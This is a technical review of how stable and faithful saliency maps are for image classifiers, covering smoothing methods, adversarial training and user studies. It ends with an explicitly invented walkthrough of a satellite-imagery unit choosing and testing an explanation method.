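They therefore also attacked the smoothed maps directly, again trying to make each map match another photograph's map. The smoothed maps ended up much less like their targets than unsmoothed maps did, even though the changes to the images were at least as visible. When attacking SmoothGrad, they searched for these changes using a softplus version of the network, which Repetto and colleagues do not describe doing. The older experiment is therefore better evidence that SmoothGrad resists an attacker who knows about it.

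That evidence is still limited. An attack can fail to reproduce a chosen map and still change the original one, and an attacker who only wants to move the highlight away from a lesion has an easier task. The attack on β-smoothing may also have stopped too early. For five of the six explanation methods, it ran for only 200 or 500 steps, compared with 500 or 1,500 against the unsmoothed maps. A smoother function may need fewer steps, but a longer attack would have shown whether these were enough.

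β-smoothing also raises a question about faithfulness, because its maps describe a network that does not make the classification. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* shows how different that network can be. It reports what happened when softplus replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The maps were the most stable in the whole comparison, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is the level of random guessing.

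The damage from the replacement depends on β and the network, so this result doesn't rule out every β-smoothed map. But Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps computed at a low β resemble those of Guided Backpropagation, which failed the weight-scrambling test by Adebayo and colleagues. Evaluators who use β-smoothing should therefore test whether the maps are faithful to the original classifier, not the smoothed copy.

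### Choosing the balance deliberately

People usually set the amount of smoothing by eye. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) report in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that Tan and Tian (2023) showed that SmoothGrad's balance between faithfulness and robustness is sensitive to such a setting. Tadesse and colleagues add that the effect is hard to predict, and that changing the setting does not consistently trade one property for the other.

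One response is to combine the noisy maps using their median instead of their mean, so that a few extreme values have little effect. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduced MeTFA, which approximates this median. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanation methods on traditional tests but raised it considerably on "robust" tests. The second result is less persuasive because the robust tests come from the same paper as MeTFA.

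Taking the median also does little to stabilize a map that switches between two states. At (1.00, 0.90) in the two-pixel model, the first pixel is brighter in most noisy copies, so its median score is 1, but at (0.90, 1.00) it is 0. An exact median therefore reproduces the original jump, whereas the mean shrinks it.

Tadesse and colleagues go further and compute the map directly from a stated balance. In their simplest version, the evaluator chooses two weights, and the computer finds the set of maps that minimises

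λF · Σ ‖hₙ − ∇S(xₙ)‖² + λR · Σ sₙₘ ‖hₙ − hₘ‖²

Here hₙ is the map for image n, and ∇S(xₙ) is the gradient of the class score. The first sum penalises maps that differ from the gradient. The second sum, over pairs of images, penalises different maps for similar images, where sₙₘ is the similarity between images n and m. The full method can add weights for smoothness between neighbouring pixels and for simplicity.

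For the images (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), with a similarity of 1, the formula gives these maps:

| Weight on stability, λR, when λF = 1 | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

Each increase in λR makes the maps more alike but worsens the first sum by a known amount. New images are a problem because changing one image's map affects the best maps for all similar images. Tadesse and colleagues solve this with Gaussian process regression, a standard way to fit a smooth function to noisy observations, treating the gradients as the observations.

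One competing approach mixes the maps of several existing methods in the best proportions, but it can never do better than those methods allow. Another uses a genetic algorithm to produce a collection of good compromises between stability and faithfulness, but the user can't ask for a particular one.

An evaluator cannot use a formula to choose the weights. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that the best choice depends on the task. People who audited a model did better with faithful explanations, even complicated ones, while people who reasoned about "what if" questions did better with stable ones. Smooth explanations helped people detect bias in a model. The same weights can also mean different things for different models, because the size of the gradients varies.

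This formula defines the plain gradient as perfectly faithful, so any smoothing reduces faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues measured faithfulness using larger changes to the image and found that some smoothing did not reduce it and could even improve it. The two findings are compatible. In the two-pixel model, lowering β from 1,000 to 10 moves the map at (1.00, 0.99) far from the gradient but halves the average infidelity. A radiologist who wonders whether a diagnosis would change if a certain patch were removed is asking about a large change, so moderate smoothing need not make the map less faithful for that purpose.

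### Training a model whose maps are stable

All these methods change the map, not the model. But Subhash and colleagues observe that part of a map's instability comes from the model's curvature. No explanation method can remove that part without misdescribing the model. An evaluator who controls the training can instead make the model smoother, so that an accurate map is also stable.

For gradient maps, both goals then point the same way. Let L be an upper limit on the size of the model's Hessian, and so on its curvature, near the image. Yeh and colleagues show that

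maximum sensitivity ≤ L · r

lowest achievable infidelity ≤ ½ · L² · (average of ‖I‖⁴)

where r is the largest distance by which the image may move and I is the change whose effect the map should predict. For a linear model, L is zero, so the gradient map is perfectly faithful as well as perfectly stable.

If the smoothed two-pixel function with β = 10 becomes the classifier itself, the map (0.52, 0.48) describes it exactly, but the model has changed. Its score at (1.00, 0.99) is 1.06 instead of 1.00, and a real classifier smoothed this way might also change its answers.

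Adversarial training is a common way to make a model smoother. At each step, a search alters the training images to make the model fail, and the model learns from the altered images. When Yeh and colleagues tried this on MNIST, the sensitivity of Input × Gradient fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. These gains are probably exaggerated, because adversarial training tends to make gradients smaller, and a fainter map moves less in absolute terms even if its pattern changes just as much. The maps had not been scaled to a common length of 1, since two maps of that length can differ by at most 2, which is less than the original sensitivity of 2.32.

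In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied how adversarial training affects saliency maps. They trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, then computed gradient and Integrated Gradients maps for 1,000 test images from each dataset.

When they added random noise to the images, maps from the adversarially trained networks kept their structure better than maps from ordinary networks. The maps were also sparser, with importance concentrated in fewer pixels. But the networks did worse on relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the model's output:

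ROS = the largest value of ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, over nearby images x′ with the same class

Here z is the set of class scores before the network converts them into probabilities, and lower ROS is better. Like the output-similarity measure of Kiourti and colleagues, ROS is meant to catch maps that change when the model's output barely changes.

Their remedy is to blur the network's feature maps slightly. After the first block of layers, a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter smooths each feature map, a small learned layer recombines the smoothed maps, and the network adds the output to the unsmoothed feature maps. The network trains with this block in place, so the saliency maps describe the same model that makes the classifications.

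| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ROS, gradient | ROS, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, with blurring | 80.3% | 66.8% | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 2.55 | 4.48 |
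| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial, with blurring | 66.6% | 13.5% | 2.77 | 5.57 |

In all six comparisons, blurring gave better ROS than adversarial training alone, but worse ROS than ordinary training. A second table in the paper lists the ROS for blurring with Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 as 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would make blurring better than ordinary training in that case. The choice of filter also matters. On Imagenette, taking the mean or median of neighbouring values gave better ROS than ordinary training, but on Fashion-MNIST both filters gave Integrated Gradients worse ROS than adversarial training alone.

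The worse ROS scores after adversarial training may not mean that the maps became less stable. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the model's output, and adversarial training is designed to keep that output steady. Suppose a small change to the image altered the map by 40% and the output by 2 points before adversarial training, and by 30% and 1 point afterward. The map is more stable, yet the ratio has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. The formula also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so a pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change. Sparse maps have many such pixels. For an analyst comparing two similar images, the improved stability under noise matters more than the worse ROS.

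Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, which removes important pixels and fills the gaps. Adversarial training left the scores roughly unchanged or raised them. Adding the blur raised the scores for gradient maps on all three collections, most clearly on Imagenette (from 0.13 to 0.19). It lowered the scores for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST (0.31 to 0.28) and Imagenette (0.40 to 0.38). Song and colleagues found that ROAD tends to give smoother maps higher scores, so the gains call for some caution.

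### What people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) without knowing which model had produced each map, and later chose the most comprehensible of three maps.

| Training | "Provides sufficient information" | "I trust the model's classification" | Chosen as most comprehensible |
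|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but they had no way to check whether a map was accurate. They trusted the ordinary networks' classifications least, although those networks were right about 90% of the time on these two collections and the other networks only about 80%. Attractive maps may therefore lead an analyst to trust a less accurate classifier.

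### The cost in accuracy and training time

The loss of accuracy is serious for anyone who needs the classifications. On Imagenette, adversarial training with blurring raised the error rate from 3.7% to 33.4%. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search could alter each pixel by a tenth of the full range, or about 25 brightness steps, and accuracy would probably have fallen less with a smaller limit. On Imagenette, however, the limit was already only one step.

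Training also takes much longer. For each batch of Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, the search for harmful changes took 40 steps, each with its own forward and backward pass, so a training update needed about 41 such passes instead of one. The Imagenette search took 20 steps.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, from May 2026, proposes an approach that takes less compute, which is to train with a larger learning rate. The learning rate scales how far the weights move at each step. A textbook case shows why this could work. In a valley with curvature c, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. Gradient descent settles only if ηc is below 2. With η = 0.1, it can settle in valleys with curvature below 20, but with η = 1 the limit is 2, so a large learning rate rules out the sharp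 valleys.

This limits curvature with respect to the weights, but the stability of a map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. The two are connected because the first layer multiplies weights by pixel values, so a small change to the image has the same effect on that layer as some small change to its weights. The paper proves that a larger learning rate also tends to reduce curvature with respect to the pixels. The proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that a ratio involving the sizes of the network's signals and weights does not fall as the learning rate rises.

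The paper compared several approaches on Imagenette. It measured how sensitive gradient maps are to attack, scaling each map to length 1 so that differences in brightness don't affect the result. A score of 0 means the map did not change, and the maximum is about 2.

| Approach | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
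| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Normal |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Normal |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times normal |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | An extra forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | An extra forward and backward pass |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Normal |
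| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Normal |

Sharpness-aware minimisation is like adversarial training, except that the search alters the weights instead of the images.

The larger learning rate gave nearly the best accuracy and low sensitivity without extra computation. Using softplus from the start also worked well on ResNet-50, and the maps described the network that made the classifications.

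However, ordinary training reached only 77% accuracy with ResNet-50, while Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3% on the same ten classes with the smaller ResNet-18. The baseline may have been undertrained, in which case normal tuning would have achieved part of the gain from a larger learning rate. Developers who have already tuned a hospital or satellite classifier's learning rate for accuracy may have little left to gain. Every network in the experiments was also trained from scratch, whereas many practical classifiers start from pretrained weights.

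This may also help explain why the two papers report different effects of adversarial training on Imagenette accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues report a fall from 96.3% to 70.8%, while the other paper reports a rise from 77% to 78%. Training with a single search step per update is milder than training with 20, and an undertrained network has less accuracy to lose. Bhusal and colleagues' higher baseline is closer to that of a classifier someone would deploy, so it is safer to plan for the large loss they report.

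Sensitivity also varies widely around the averages. With the larger learning rate, ResNet-50 averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so an attacker could probably still change some maps substantially. The comparison covers accuracy, sensitivity and compute, but not faithfulness. Lower curvature should also make gradient maps more faithful, but an evaluator would need to check.

For maps based on a transformer's attention, a larger learning rate can reduce stability. Standard attention gives each patch of the image a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the network has to spread them almost evenly, no attack can change them much, but the map is then nearly flat for every image. Larger learning rates concentrated the network's attention on fewer patches, which made the maps more specific but easier to disturb. A different form of attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, removed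 this trade-off in the experiments. But it can't reuse the parameters of existing pretrained transformers, and the benefit depended heavily on the choice of activation function.

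## Choosing and testing a method before analysts use it

The published rankings conflict, and none covers a satellite unit's own classifier and images, so a unit that wants to show its analysts saliency maps has to run its own tests. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, so that only a few methods have to go through the more laborious attacks.

The example below follows an imaginary imagery unit through each step, and all its figures are invented. The unit receives two million satellite tiles a day, each 224 by 224 pixels. A ResNet-50 labels them "transport aircraft", "fighter", "helicopter" or "no aircraft" and flags about 300 a day for an analyst. The analyst would see the label, a confidence score and an outline around the highest-scoring tenth of the saliency map. The candidate saliency methods are Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline,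 SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM++ and RISE.

### Step 1: state the threat model

Baniecki and Biecek describe a scheme that sorts attacks on training data by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The same headings work for attacks on images. The unit fills them in as follows:

- **Goal:** make an analyst doubt a correct "transport aircraft" label by moving the outline off the aircraft.
- **Knowledge:** the classifier's weights, the explanation method and its settings. The unit has kept its weights secret, but it started from a public model, so it assumes the worst.
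- **Capability:** change each pixel by up to two brightness steps out of 255.
- **Strategy:** alter tiles at the outside vendor that delivers them. The attacker cannot reach the training data or the unit's software.

Vadillo and colleagues describe a different kind of attack, in which an expert has misjudged an image and the attacker makes the model output the same wrong label. This changes the predicted class, so a test of map stability would not detect it. The unit needs a separate test of whether an attacker can change the model's labels.

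The unit trained its own classifier. If it had bought one, the saliency maps would be poor evidence that the model was sound, however stable they were, because whoever controls a model can also shape its maps. A buyer should test the model's predictions instead. For an aircraft classifier, the buyer could check accuracy on tiles from overcast days, when aircraft cast no shadows. Natural images suit this test better than edited ones, which a dishonest supplier's model could treat differently. The contract should give the buyer the weights and the right to repeat the tests after every update. If the stakes justify the cost, the buyer can train the final model itself.

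### Step 2: discard methods that fail basic faithfulness tests

The unit first scrambles the classifier's weights and recomputes the maps. It uses tiles of crowded airfields because this test is less reliable on images of a single object. Two unrelated outlines, each covering a tenth of the tile, share about 10% of their area by chance. With Guided Backpropagation, the outlines from before and after scrambling share 78%, so the unit discards that method. With the other methods, they share between 12% and 19%.

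The next test uses the real classifier. The unit fills the outlined area with pixels from the surrounding ground and records how far the class score falls. It then restores the tile and repeats the step with an outline from another tile's map. If a method is faithful, filling the area from the tile's own map should usually lower the score more than filling the area from the other map.

The borrowed outline comes from the same explanation method, so its shape is similar and the comparison is fair. The test also needs aircraft in different positions, or the two outlines would often cover the same spot.

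A random map would win half of these comparisons, and the unit has set a minimum of 75%. Grad-CAM++ wins 88%, RISE 86% and SmoothGrad 82%. Integrated Gradients wins only 58%, possibly because a black baseline gives dark shadows almost no score. The unit could try another baseline, but it would have to test that version from the beginning.

### Step 3: attack the remaining methods

The unit tests the method on 200 correctly labelled tiles that it did not use when choosing settings. The attacker must keep the predicted class and may change the confidence by at most five percentage points. A tile passes if at least half of the original outline remains after the attack, and the unit requires 80% of tiles to pass.

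SmoothGrad and RISE use random sampling, so the unit first runs each twice on unaltered tiles. As a second check, it adds random noise of the same size as the attack. At least 98% of tiles pass both checks, so any large failure under attack will be due to the attack itself.

Grad-CAM++ fails quickly. An attack that follows the derivative of the map leaves only 31% of tiles with half their outline.

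With SmoothGrad, 93% of tiles pass the same attack, which would be enough for the unit to accept the method. But a ReLU network's gradient maps provide little information to guide this attack's search. The unit therefore repeats the search on a copy of the network that uses softplus, with fresh noise at every step and several different starting points. It then tests the altered tiles on the original network. Only 58% pass this time, so the unit does not accept SmoothGrad.

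RISE needs a different adaptive attack. An attacker with the weights can differentiate its formula:

∂RISEᵢ/∂x = (1/(N·p)) · Σₖ mₖ(i) · mₖ · ∇S(x · mₖ)

Each mask mₖ requires one forward and one backward pass. With 200 fresh masks per step and 100 steps, an attack takes 20,000 passes per tile, or 4 million for the whole test. At 500 passes a second, the test takes a little over two hours. The unit then recomputes the final maps with the full 1,000 masks, and 84% of tiles pass the test.

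This figure is only an upper limit. It is also invented, and RISE's success here does not show how it would do on a real classifier.

### Step 4: add the degradations the sensors produce

The documentation for the Natural Robustness Toolkit, or NRTK, includes a guide that combines it with XAITK-Saliency on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use. The guide works through these stages:

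1. Take 27 test images and a ConvNeXt classifier.
2. Apply five levels of blur, then five levels of salt noise, which turns up to 20% of the pixels white.
3. Plot the classifier's accuracy at each level.
4. Compute RISE maps with 200 masks, one for the true class and one for the predicted class.
5. Compare those two maps.

Accuracy fell sharply as image quality declined. In one example, salt noise changed the prediction to "residential", and the focus of the saliency map shifted from the edges of the image, which had suggested an industrial area, towards the centre.

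The map scores compare the maps for two classes on the same altered image, not the maps before and after the change, so they don't measure stability. According to the guide, the two maps differ more as blur increases, but in its own figures the sum of squared differences falls from 0.155 without blur to between 0.106 and 0.117 with it. The 0.155 also suggests that the classifier got the unblurred image wrong, because a correct prediction would make the two maps the same.

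A unit can still use the workflow if it changes the comparison. The imaginary unit computes the map for the same class before and after each degradation, and only counts tiles whose predicted class stays the same and whose confidence barely changes. It sets the strength of haze, compression and motion blur from its own sensors' records. In the worst case, 96% of tiles pass with Grad-CAM++, 88% with RISE and 79% with SmoothGrad.

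None of this replaces step 3, because NRTK applies blur and noise without searching for the most damaging change. But a unit that trusts the source of its images could reasonably skip the attack, and it would then choose Grad-CAM++ based on these figures.

### Step 5: compare with a random map and a constant map

The unit now adds two dummy methods. One draws a new random map every time. The other draws the same disc on every tile.

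| Map | Faithfulness | Stability under attack | Stability, worst degradation | Average of faithfulness and attack stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant disc | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Random map | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 88% | 31% | 96% | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 82% | 58% | 79% | 0.70 |
| RISE | 86% | 84% | 88% | 0.85 |

The disc scores 0% for faithfulness because its own outline and the borrowed one are identical, so neither can cause a larger fall than the other. Only RISE meets both minimums, 75% for faithfulness and 80% for stability. Averaging the two scores would make SmoothGrad look acceptable, even though an attacker can move most of its outline on 42% of tiles.

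Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose just such an average, which they call a Trust Score:

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1

The score is a weighted sum of robustness, or stability (R), and fidelity, or faithfulness (F). Both weights are 0.5 unless the auditor changes them. A constant map with R = 1 and F = 0 scores 0.50, higher than the 0.475 for a mediocre but informative method with R = 0.55 and F = 0.40.

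Lowering α below 0.47 would reverse that result, but a method with R = 0.55 and F = 0.20 would need an α below 0.31 to beat the constant map. Multiplying the two scores would give the constant map a score of 0, but a very stable method with a faithfulness of only 0.25 could still beat the informative method. Setting a separate minimum for each score avoids the problem. If the auditor requires at least 0.50 for stability and 0.35 for faithfulness, the informative method passes and the constant map fails.

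Ralinirina and colleagues tested their framework on 253 records about food security in Madagascar, each with 83 features. They predicted the level of malnutrition with three types of classifier and a more heavily regularised version of each. They explained the predictions with LIME and the Shapley-value method SHAP, and measured robustness by adding random noise. Trust Scores ranged from 0.640 to 0.871. The experiment included no images and no deliberate attacks.

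The study's main finding was that classifiers with nearly perfect test results could still produce uninformative explanations. For some records, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero when it explained XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. To compare such explanations, the framework adds a tiny constant to each score, which makes a blank explanation perfectly uniform. SHAP with XGBoost had the highest robustness in the study, 0.978. The blank explanations probably raised that figure, which suggests that the constant-map problem occurs in practice.

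The fidelity formula has a more serious fault:

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

The fidelity formula that Ralinirina and colleagues use gives 1 when removing the top features changes nothing, but they interpret a value near 1 as meaning that removal noticeably changes the prediction. On the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by an average of 1.6%, and removing SHAP's changed it by 16.1%. LIME still received the higher fidelity and the higher Trust Score (0.812 against 0.729). If fidelity is instead defined as the size of the change, SHAP has the higher Trust Score, about 0.47 against 0.43. Readers therefore can't tell from the published scores which method is more faithful.

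### Step 6: record the settings and acceptance limits

The unit wrote down its limits before it saw any results so that it couldn't adjust them to suit a favourite method. It also records every setting that affects the map. For RISE and its object-detection version, OpenTeams lists the number of masks, the size of the masking grid, the probability that a pixel stays visible, the fill colour, the random seed and the number of processing threads. The number of threads matters because, with several threads, two runs with the same seed can give slightly different maps.

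Mistakes in these settings can go unnoticed because the software still produces a map. OpenTeams uses an average grey of (111, 112, 111) in most of its examples, but the last one uses (111, 112, 11), which is olive. The NRTK guide multiplies an average colour of (95, 96, 93) by 255 and stores the result in 8 bits. The numbers overflow and become (161, 160, 163), a much lighter grey than intended.

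The unit's record for its chosen method reads:

- **Method:** RISE with 1,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid, half the pixels visible, average-grey fill, fixed seed, one thread.
- **Display:** an outline around the highest-scoring tenth of the map, with the same rule for every tile.
- **Limits:** at least 75% for faithfulness, and at least 80% for stability under attack and under each degradation.
- **Retest:** after any change to the classifier, the sensors or the explanation software.

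The display rule matters because, according to OpenTeams, the range of scores differs from map to map. The same shade of red can therefore mean a strong effect in one heatmap and a weak one in another.

The record also has to state which tiles get a map. The computing time for RISE is proportional to the number of masks, and OpenTeams says small objects need more masks than large ones. If one processor can run the model 2,000 times a second, it can classify the day's two million tiles in 17 minutes. Mapping all of them with 1,000 masks each would take more than 11 days, but mapping only the 300 flagged tiles would take two and a half minutes.

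### Step 7: test whether the map improves decisions

A map can pass all these tests and still be useless to an analyst. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of which covered saliency maps and other methods that score parts of the input.

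Across all types of explanation, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that it rose. The better-controlled studies of heatmaps found much less effect on decisions:

- Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The last step was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the explanations changed were changes for the worse.
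- Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency doctors predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work. The doctors did not change their diagnoses.
- Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. Accuracy fell compared with the simplest display.

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, but these three are among them.

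Some results are positive. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. As the title suggests, the explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, so the gain may not carry over to an ordinary heatmap.

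*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a rise from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. This is weaker evidence, because only three radiologists took part. They also always read each scan without the map first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the scan a second time.

### Whether people notice a misleading map

Even experts often follow a model that is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

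That experiment used no heatmaps, but the evidence so far suggests that a map might not have exposed the error. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those heatmaps by hand, so the result was not due to a particular explanation method. An eye-tracking study by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe.

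In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, genetics specialists lost more confidence after seeing a wrong prediction when it came with a saliency map (0.154, against 0.056 without one). This would be a benefit, but the uncertainty was large, and wrong predictions misled some participants in both groups.

Unlike these studies, which varied whether the prediction was right, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the heatmap was right. Its 200 participants saw line graphs and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The AI's choice depended on whether one stretch of the graph held a peak or a valley, and the heatmap was supposed to mark that stretch. Each group of participants saw heatmaps that overlapped the correct stretch to a different degree.

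| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | Not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

With the two worst maps, people did little better than guessing, yet well over a third thought they understood the AI. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A small gain on a faithfulness test may therefore make no difference to the user. Baer and colleagues deliberately used non-experts, and graphs rather than photographs, so that participants could not use prior knowledge to make up for a bad map.

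A misleading map may also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 people tried to predict an image classifier's decisions. One group trained with maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image but contained no information about the classifier, and this group did worse than people who saw no map.

### A trial with the unit's own analysts

None of these studies tested satellite analysts, so the unit runs its own trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. The unit does the same with its analysts. Twelve analysts judge 120 tiles each, and the classifier's label is deliberately wrong for a quarter of them. Each analyst sees a third of the tiles with the label alone, a third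 with the label and the RISE outline, and a third with the label and an outline taken from another tile. No analyst sees the same tile twice, and the tiles rotate between the three displays across analysts.

These are the invented results, from 480 decisions per display:

| Display | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 61 | 22 |
| Label and RISE outline | 64 | 21 |
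| Label and borrowed outline | 60 | 24 |

The differences are too small to show that the outline helps. The analysts also did about as well with a borrowed outline as with the real one, which suggests they paid little attention to either. The unit leaves the maps out of the analysts' display and gives them to the team that evaluates the classifier, which can use them to look for problems such as a reliance on shadows.

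The unit could also test showing analysts a few confirmed tiles of the same aircraft type next to the new one. Ud Din and colleagues found more consistent benefits from example-based explanations, such as showing clinicians similar past cases, although only 11 of the studies covered them.
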